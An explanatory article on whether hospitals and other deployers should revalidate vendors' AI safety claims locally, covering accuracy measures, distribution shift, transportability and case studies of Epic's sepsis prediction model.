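# Should deployers revalidate a vendor's safety claims before trusting an AI system?

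## What does it mean to revalidate a vendor's safety claim?

A company offers a hospital an alarm that reads patients' electronic records and warns nurses when a patient appears to be developing a particular disease. The company says the alarm catches 80% of cases. Before switching it on, the hospital can accept that figure or check whether it holds for its own patients.

To revalidate a vendor's safety claim is to gather evidence on it again, in the setting where the system will be used. The *vendor* is the organisation that builds or sells an AI system and makes claims about it. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system to use, such as a hospital. Factories that buy automated control systems face much the same decision as the hospital about whether to trust the vendor's claims and so, less obviously, do states and cities that allow driverless taxis on their roads. The vendor's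 evidence usually comes from somewhere else, such as other hospitals, other streets or a test bay at the vendor's own site.

### The parts of a claim

A *safety claim* is a statement that a system's errors or harms stay within a stated limit under stated conditions. "Catches 80% of cases" is incomplete. It includes a measure (the share of cases caught) and a limit (80%), but omits which version of the alarm the vendor tested and under what conditions. A fuller claim would be that version 3.1, set to sound at a risk score of 6 or higher, catches at least 80% of cases among adult inpatients at teaching hospitals, counting only alarms that come before the doctors' own diagnosis. The hospital can check this claim against its own situation, and might find that the vendor would install version 3.4 or that a third of the hospital's patients are children.

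The version matters more for AI than for most hospital equipment. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) pointed out in a letter to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that developers design AI tools to adapt and keep updating. Some clinical models stay fixed between releases, but after each release the old test results apply to a version that nobody is running any more.

Standards engineers also want a claim to state its uncertainty and duration. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a precisely defined property stays within limits, with limits on the uncertainty as well, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. (The wording comes from a 2019 international standard, which ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) has since replaced.) If the vendor's test included 100 cases and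 the alarm caught 80, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 87%, so the data do not establish "at least 80%" even for the hospitals that supplied them. On duration, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) remarks that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one.

### What the percentages measure

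Suppose the vendor's test covered 1,000 patients, with these invented results:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the alarm detects, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease who don't trigger the alarm, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. The vendor's 80% is therefore true, but more than half the alarms are false, and that is mostly what a nurse on the ward will experience. On a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 have the disease, an alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity would sound about 114 times and be correct 16 times, a positive predictive value of 14%.

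Most of these systems produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The *AUC* (area under the curve, also called the "c-statistic") doesn't depend on the threshold chosen. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of alarms are correct, or that the system catches 80% of cases.

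*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a model assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten should turn out to have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe this happening with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, nearly three times the actual rate. Yet the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. A vendor who had promised only an AUC of at least 0.75 would have kept that promise throughout, while a surgeon who used the predicted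 risk to decide whom to operate on would have turned away patients because their risk was overestimated.

### Verification, validation and paperwork

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which is checking that it serves its purpose where it is used. For example, a specification might require 80% sensitivity and an alarm within one minute of a certain blood result, and the product might deliver both. But if doctors at a hospital order that blood test only when they already suspect the disease, the alarm will tell them nothing new. The product then passes verification but fails validation, even though the vendor made no mistake.

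The vocabulary is not settled, and NIST's draft framework for AI testing still invites comments on how to define both words. Medical statisticians use "validation" more loosely, for almost any measurement of a model's accuracy. *Internal validation* uses patients from the same population that the developers built the model on. *External validation* uses data from a site that did not supply the training data. *Local validation* means testing with the deployer's own data, equipment, people and procedures. An external validation at two hospitals in Ohio is therefore not a local validation for a hospital in Texas, although a sales presentation may call the product "externally validated" without explaining the difference. The BMJ article *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people mistake the word "validated" for a sign of approval. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley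 and colleagues, 2022) proposes describing a model as "valid for" a particular population and setting, never simply as "valid".

*Planning for local validation and integrating a digital technology*, guidance from Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, divides the work between the developer and the health service that adopts the product. The developer has a legal duty to deliver the product with defined levels of safety performance. The health service should then check that the product reaches the required levels with its own patients, staff and computers. The MHRA calls this check essential, but the law does not require it.

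A deployer can do part of this checking by reading the vendor's documents and asking whether the tests took place in conditions like its own. American hospitals have had unusual help with this since January 2025, because developers of federally certified health-record software had to make 31 facts about each predictive tool available to users, including its intended population, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the resulting "model card" to a nutrition label. The federal health IT office (ONC) has now dropped the requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule of October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives December 28 as the date the requirement lapses. ONC's reasons included the cost of compliance and clinicians'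 rare use of the cards during care. Some commenters replied that the real readers are a hospital's procurement, governance and safety teams. They seem right, since a purchasing committee might examine a tool's training data when a nurse on shift would not.

Still, documents can only show a mismatch. To learn the alarm's sensitivity at a hospital that has never run it, somebody has to run a new test or record the system's live decisions. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The gap isn't an exact error rate, since human reviewers also make mistakes, but nobody would have learned of it from a model card. Hospitals still need the documents, because one that measures 71% sensitivity has no vendor promise to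 compare that figure with unless the claim was documented.

### Who claims, who checks and who gets hurt

In clinical AI, the vendor makes the safety claim, but patients bear most of the harm if it is wrong, whether from a missed case or unnecessary treatment. The FDA reviews tools that count as medical devices, but many of the decision-support tools inside health-record software fall outside that review, so the hospital is the most likely to check them. Legal responsibility is in dispute. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association published a brief assigning separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health organisations.

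The company that builds a robotaxi's driving system usually also runs the fleet, so it is both vendor and deployer, and no separate buyer questions its safety claims before the cars go on the road. The outside checker, if there is one, is a state or a city. It has to judge whether evidence from one place applies to another, and it depends heavily on data from the company. A claim about a driving system holds only within its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the company designed it. Passengers share the risk with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, most of whom never agreed to it.

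Industrial automation has the most orderly process for testing a vendor's system. When a supplier builds a control system for a chemical plant, for example, the parties test it at the supplier's premises (the *factory acceptance test*) and again after installation (the *site acceptance test*). The IEC standard *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024) sets out requirements and checklists for both tests, and helps the owner, buyer and vendor agree beforehand on who does what. If the system fails later, the plant's workers and neighbours may be hurt, and the owner loses production. The IEC describes both tests as demonstrations that the system meets its specification, which makes them verification in the terms above. Even the site test can leave open whether the specification was any good, so a deployer may get local testing without validation, or validation without local testing.

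### Three answers

One possible policy is central certification, in which a regulator or other expert body examines the system and the vendor's evidence, and every deployer relies on the result. Many of the people who would otherwise have to do the testing like this idea. In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices built on generative AI, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The vendor does have the engineers and the training data, and one thorough evaluation could serve a thousand hospitals, many of which employ nobody who could repeat it. The providers also have an interest, since whoever evaluates a tool is likely to share the blame when it fails.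 The AHA asked the FDA to go beyond a one-off certificate and set risk-based standards under which vendors would keep measuring performance after deployment.

The scope of a certificate also matters. Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*, reports that the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, certified a hospital system, not a product. Such a certificate may be good evidence that the organisation manages its AI tools carefully, but it gives no figure for how many cases a particular alarm will miss.

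The opposite policy is to test each model at every site before deployment, then repeat the test at intervals for as long as the model is in use. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues for this policy in medicine, because an external validation supports a claim only about one population, in one facility, during one period. The paper recommends testing first on the hospital's historical records and then in a *silent trial*, in which the system runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people treating the patients. The need for local testing is greatest for models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works as well as how sick its patients are, and the paper cites a widely sold sepsis alarm that did much worse in later studies than its vendor had reported. If a model for predicting readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, the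 paper says, one would have to ask how that was possible. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before use, and note that even good results from tens of varied locations would not guarantee good results at the next one.

A middle policy is to retest according to the risk and how much the intended setting differs from the tested one. Sperrin and colleagues, who supply most of the reasoning about difference, call it the *validation gap*. Their example is T-MACS, a model that estimates whether patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. Its developers built it with data from a Manchester hospital and tested it at other Manchester hospitals, so the evidence suits a hospital in that city. A London hospital would need a new assessment, and a further study from Australia and New Zealand would not help it much. Sperrin and colleagues accept that a full new validation may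 be unnecessary when the gap is small and the model has performed well in earlier tests across varied sites. They also accept that careful internal validation can be enough when the development data are plentiful and represent the intended setting.

A deployer can sometimes estimate how a system will perform on its own population without a new test, by reweighting the vendor's results. Say the alarm catches 85% of cases in patients under 65 and 70% of cases in older patients. If two thirds of the cases in the vendor's test were in younger patients, overall sensitivity is 80%. A hospital where only one third of cases are in younger patients should expect 75%. This estimate assumes that the alarm's sensitivity within each age group is the same at the hospital as it was in the vendor's test.

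Youssef and colleagues doubt that assumption. They write that no one has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that two hospitals with similar patients may differ in workflow and equipment in ways that hurt a model's performance. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* offers more hope that statisticians can quantify the gap once they specify the context of use precisely, though it adds that the gap may widen with time. The kind of difference also matters. A hospital can reweight for age because age is in the record, but a habit of ordering a blood test late may not be in any record, and a hospital that has never run the alarm is unlikely to guess the habit's effect. How much that ignorance matters depends on the risk. A wrong guess about a tool that predicts missed appointments wastes some clinic slots, while a wrong guess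 about the disease alarm leaves patients untreated.

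## Why can a claim hold in one place and fail in another, and what carries over?

A vendor's test figures describe one set of cases. A *distribution shift* is a difference between those cases and the ones the system meets in use, and it can make a true claim false even when the software hasn't changed. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "institutional shift", caused by moving a model to a new hospital, from "operational shift", caused by changes over time within the same hospital. Both have similar causes, such as new patients, equipment or procedures, so a hospital's own test results can also go out of date.

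### One alarm on two wards

The simplest cause is a different rate of the disease. It is why the previous section's alarm, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, did so much worse on the ward where the disease was rarer. Side by side, for 1,000 patients on each ward:

| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
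| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The number of false alarms barely moves, because most patients on both wards don't have the disease, but the number of correct alarms drops by four fifths. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × rate) ÷ (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

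The share of alarms that are correct is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, on the first ward and 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%, on the second. A nurse on the second ward answers about six false alarms for each correct one. To reach 47% there without missing more cases, the alarm would need a specificity of about 98%, which means 18 false alarms per 1,000 patients instead of 98.

Calibration also gets worse. If the model's risk estimates were accurate on the first ward, a patient on the second ward whose estimated risk is 50% has an actual risk of about 16%.

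All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from site to site. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that this depends partly on whether the outcome causes the model's inputs or the inputs cause the outcome. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the findings that the model uses. If two sites differ only in how common the disease is, sick patients look the same at both, and so do healthy ones. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC then do not change, but the model is no longer calibrated. In prognosis, the inputs usually help cause the outcome, as age and cholesterol do for a future heart attack. The AUC will differ at a clinic with older patients, but two people with the same age and cholesterol should have the same risk at either clinic, so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated.

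van Amsterdam checked the AUC half of this prediction against 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The relative change in AUC had about eight times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. Only 11 of the models were diagnostic, so the ratio is rough, and the data on calibration were missing. The theory still gives a hospital something to look for. If a diagnostic model's AUC falls at a new site, something other than the disease rate has probably changed. And if AUC and calibration both hold, the two sites may simply have been too alike to test the model much.

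### Different patients, machines and records

A test's sensitivity and specificity often vary with the group of people tested. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most diseases come in degrees, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the borderline. A pregnancy test would look better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are only just pregnant. Introductory accounts often consider only differences in the disease rate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, treats sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable" for practical purposes.

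In their worked example, a family doctor finds two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. One compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The other tested people from the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have an infection, 78% of positive results will be correct by the first report's figures and 50% by the second's. Both calculations use the same infection rate, so the whole gap comes from the mix of cases in each study.

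The example is hypothetical, but Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with the disease rate, and specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each percentage point that the rate rose. If the same relationship held for the two wards, specificity on the second ward would be between about 91% and 94%, and 15% to 21% of alarms there would be correct instead of 14%. Sensitivity typically falls when a test moves to a population with less disease, which would offset some of this improvement. The simple calculation therefore gets the size of the problem about right.

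Differences in equipment can matter more than differences in patients. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial AI with one threshold on images from a Swiss screening programme. It flagged 90.5% of the cancers on images from Siemens machines but 65.7% on images from Philips machines. The Philips group had only 35 cancers, so its true figure could lie anywhere between 48% and 81%. Still, the radiologists who read those images had caught 33 of the 35. The vendor had trained the AI mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Choosing a separate threshold for each device raised the Philips figure only to 77.1%.

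A software update to the scanner can do similar damage. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) surveyed 498 British machines for *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* and found up to seven versions of the workstation software in use on a single model. They cite a study in which an update barely changed how the images looked to the human eye but made an AI recall about four times as many women for further tests. Resetting the AI's threshold brought recalls back to normal.

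AUC is a poor check for this sort of shift. If an update raises every patient's score, the ranking of patients and the AUC can stay the same while many more scores cross the threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found this problem when they ran Google's mammography AI silently at two London screening services. The AUC was 0.98, as in their earlier test, but the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, so they had to reset the threshold. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose realigning the scores automatically after such a change. Realignment can fix a threshold problem, but it can't fix a model that ranks patients badly on the new machine.

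For models that read patient records, differences in coding habits matter in the way that differences in scanners do for imaging models. The six sites in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* each used a different set of codes for vancomycin, an injectable antibiotic, and only the training site's codes seemed to give the model a strong enough signal to use. Hospitals also differ in when they order tests. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, point out that doctors order many tests because they already suspect something. A model can therefore treat the mere presence of a result as a sign of the doctor's suspicion, but that sign is much weaker at a hospital that runs the same test on everyone.

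### Different outcomes, shortcuts and staff

Two sites with the same kinds of patients and machines can still get different results because they count different things. Kelly and colleagues report that the Google AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% in one analysis of their British data and 91.3% in another. The lower figure includes every cancer found within 39 months of the mammogram, while the higher one includes only the cancers that screening found at the time. Of the 2,001 cancers in the longer count, 1,125 were found later, and the AI had flagged about a quarter of those. Both figures are legitimate, but a hospital that used the narrow definition and measured 80% would seem to have beaten a vendor's 54%, even though its result was worse than the comparable 91.3%.

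The same rule can mean different things in two places. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* describes a model that predicts whether a patient will stay more than four days after lung surgery, and warns that discharge criteria, social support and bed management may all change what "more than four days" means. How a hospital labels its cases also affects which of van Amsterdam's predictions applies. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether someone could change the label by editing the picture. Editing a picture of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy diagnosis, because the disease caused the appearance. It could change the label if a doctor judged the lesion "suspicious" by looking at it, and in that case the model is predicting the doctor's judgement.

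A model may also learn a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. The best-known medical case is from 2018, but models can still learn shortcuts in the same way. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would have scored an AUC of 0.861.

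Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled images from Mount Sinai and NIH, and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. On the pooled images, the network could use the source hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, which doesn't help when every image comes from the same hospital. The Indiana score mostly reflects how well the network performed without that shortcut. A separate network, trained to identify the source of an image, was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals. When Zech and colleagues resampled the training data to make pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the AUC on pooled images rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. A buyer who sees one figure pooled across several hospitals should therefore ask for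 each hospital's figure separately.

Lasko and colleagues object to calling this cheating. A radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and removing all site-specific information could make a model much less accurate. Their objection is fair as long as the model is used where it learned the pattern.

The last cause is the staff who use the output. Youssef and colleagues note that a model's usefulness depends on how they respond to it, which varies between teams and hospitals and over time. Suppose the alarm catches 80 of 100 cases at each of two hospitals. At the first, staff would have noticed 30 of those 80 in time without the alarm, and they act on 40 of the other 50. At the second, staff would have noticed 60, and they act on 10 of the other 20. The alarm has the same sensitivity at both hospitals, but it helps 40 patients at the first and 10 at the second.

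Staff can also change whether a prediction comes true. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because they were more likely to go straight to intensive care. The prediction was accurate under that policy. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive.

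### When can a hospital recompute the result?

Some of these differences can be corrected on paper. The best account of when this is legitimate is by Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment, and ask what the effect would be in New York, where people are older and nobody has run a trial. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, then the answer is:

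P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over the age groups z

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, "do(x)" means the experimenter sets the treatment, and the star marks New York. The first term on the right is the effect in each age group, which comes from the Los Angeles trial. The second is the share of New Yorkers in each age group, which would come from a census. The previous section reweighted the alarm's sensitivity by age in the same way.

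Now suppose that nobody recorded age, only skill in the language, which rises with age but has no effect on the outcome. Skill levels differ between New York and Los Angeles. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The data on skill look the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transferring a result requires knowing why the two places differ, and that this cannot be learned from statistics alone.

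Hospitals can make the same mistake with the disease rate. Suppose the records show that 10% of patients on the first ward have the disease, but only 2% on the second. If the disease is rarer on the second ward, 14% of alarms there will be correct. If it is just as common but doctors test for it less often, 47% of alarms will still point to a sick patient, though most of those patients will have no recorded diagnosis. The hospital can't tell from the recorded rates which explanation is true.

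The method that Pearl and Bareinboim propose is to draw a diagram of what causes what, then mark every mechanism that might differ between the two places. Leaving a mechanism unmarked is a substantive assumption, and somebody has to defend it. If none of the marked differences can affect the result, it carries over unchanged. If they act only through things that the new site can measure, a formula may combine the old result with the new measurements. If every mechanism carries a mark, the old study is no help and the new site must start from scratch. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give a test that works for any such diagram. (Medical statisticians also use the word "transportability", but for a property of the model. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* it means that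 a model keeps its performance in a separate population.)

The theory is mainly about the effects of treatments, but it is also meant to help with purely statistical findings, such as accuracy figures. For the alarm, if only the disease rate differs, the hospital needs one local number, the true rate. If the mix of ages differs as well, it also needs its own age mix among patients with and without the disease, plus the vendor's results broken down by age. But if the difference is in how the disease leads to a score, as with a new laboratory analyser, different drug codes or a habit of testing late, counting patients is not enough. The hospital has to run the alarm on patients whose true condition it knows, and how many it needs is a separate problem.

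Reweighting has a modest record in practice. It brought little benefit in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, where models trained at one hospital generally did worse at the others. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys whose performance dropped sharply on new patients, who were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right side. When the developers adjusted for both differences, the AUC improved only slightly. The differences that are easy to count may often not be the ones that lower performance. A purchasing committee can therefore trust a bad recomputed figure more than a good one. A recomputed 14% is reason enough to reject the alarm or ask for a different threshold, but a recomputed 47% only justifies going on to a test.

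### Three classes of evidence

The less a vendor's evidence depends on the setting where it was gathered, the more of it carries over. Some facts concern the artefact alone, such as whether the code contains a known flaw or how often a sensor fails. These carry over if the version and settings are the same. For hardware, the heat, vibration, power supply and hours of use must match too, since a failure rate from an air-conditioned test bay may not hold next to a furnace. When these conditions match, repeating the vendor's test at every site is mostly a waste. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that vendors regularly update even the mammography products that regulators have cleared, so deployers still need to check that the artefact is the same.

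Accuracy measures, such as an alarm's sensitivity or the share of pedestrians that a driving system detects at night, depend on both the AI system and its inputs. For sensitivity and specificity to carry over, two sites must use the same system and define the disease in the same way. The scores of sick patients must also have the same distribution at both sites, as must the scores of healthy patients. This usually requires a similar mix of patients, similar machines and similar record-keeping. For positive predictive value to carry over, the disease rate must also be the same. Calibration carries over only if patients with the same recorded features have the same risk at both sites. A hospital might therefore reasonably accept a vendor's figure for one measure and reject its figure for another.

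The harm a system prevents depends on the system, its inputs and the people involved. A robotaxi's rate of injuries per million miles likewise depends on how other drivers behave. Such evidence carries over to a new site only if the site matches the original in everything that accuracy depends on, and staff have the same time to respond and follow the same procedures. The standard of care without the system must also match, because harm prevented is the difference between outcomes with and without it. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of the two human readers of each mammogram with the AI. Detection reached 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women both at services that send every recall to a review panel and at services that send only disagreements. The gain was 17.7% for the first group and 20.2% for the second, because the first started from 8.7 cancers per 1,000 and the second from 8.5.

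Deployers most want this third kind of evidence, but it is the hardest to apply elsewhere. In the German screening study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. The 119 radiologists chose when to use the AI. A programme that made it compulsory, or that had only one radiologist read each image, would need to measure its own detection rate.

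## What have hospitals found when they tested clinical AI on their own patients?

The best-known local test of a clinical AI involved a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that kills about 270,000 Americans a year. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 and is supplied by Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* explains that the model did not need FDA review before use and that nobody monitored it across hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, including Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Karandeep Singh, who chaired a machine learning committee there, found that no independent researcher had validated the model.

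*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had claimed at least 0.76 in its information sheet, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and at Michigan's alarm threshold, a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It flagged 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight of those flagged had sepsis.

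Doctors were already treating many of these patients. About 60% of those the model missed got antibiotics promptly anyway, as did most of those it flagged. That leaves 183 flagged patients, 7% of all the sepsis cases, who did not get antibiotics promptly and whom an alarm might have helped. Nearly 700 others had neither an alarm nor prompt antibiotics. The alarm would also have created a lot of work. Healthcare Innovation reports that staff who responded every time a score passed 6 would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

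### Why was Michigan's figure so much lower?

One reason is that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, using billing codes to decide who had sepsis. Singh objected that hospitals bill differently and that the codes are probably inaccurate. The Michigan team used clinical criteria, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition.

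The timing was a bigger problem. Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, and antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. A patient's score could therefore go up because a doctor had already spotted the infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at Michigan. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time throwing away more of the late scores:

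| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing, though some drop in accuracy is expected when a model has less data.

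The hospital and the software are the same in all three rows, yet the AUC varies by 0.40, about three times the gap between Epic's 0.76 and Michigan's 0.63. Much of that gap may therefore have had little to do with Michigan's patients. A hospital that tested the model using billing codes and every score until discharge might well have confirmed Epic's figure, and then bought an alarm that mostly flagged what doctors already knew. Local validation is therefore reliable only if its definitions are sound. However, researchers at almost any large hospital could have found this fault, and one published study was enough to warn the others.

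In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh accepts that Epic's analysis is correct under the definition of sepsis it used, but says that a definition based on billing codes alone is not clinically meaningful.

### Epic's reply

Among other objections to the Michigan study, Epic argued that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. Kamran and colleagues note that the threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have missed more cases without changing the AUC.

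Epic also told Pew that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had not acknowledged two earlier studies. The calibration complaint has some merit if Epic meant refitting the model to local data, which can change how it ranks patients. Rescaling the scores alone would have left the AUC at 0.63.

Epic's best reply was to cite a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated its sepsis alarm with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes another favourable study, by Case Western Reserve University and the Cleveland health system MetroHealth. An alarm with poor accuracy could still save lives if it gets a hospital to take sepsis more seriously, though an association at one health system can't show that the alarm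 caused the reduction in deaths.

Results for the original model also varied a lot between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study by researchers from three universities of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine networked hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest this is because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems very sick patients have. They concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, but the hospitals with the most sepsis have the most to gain from a good alarm.

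### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it first.

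| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at its own three test sites, and this time the claim held up. Michigan's AUC was just below that range, and two health systems had AUCs well above it. The new version also outperformed the original at every site. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so the original's worst fault seems largely fixed.

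A purchasing committee that looked only at the AUC would miss the differences in the other three rows. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Each health system had retrained its own copy of the model, so the scores aren't really on the same scale, and a hospital that used another's threshold could get far too many alarms or far too few. The last row reflects Epic's advice not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

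The alarm may also have affected the results, because the hospitals were using it while they tested it. The study counts a case as sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a false alarm that prompted those orders could be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using the old one.

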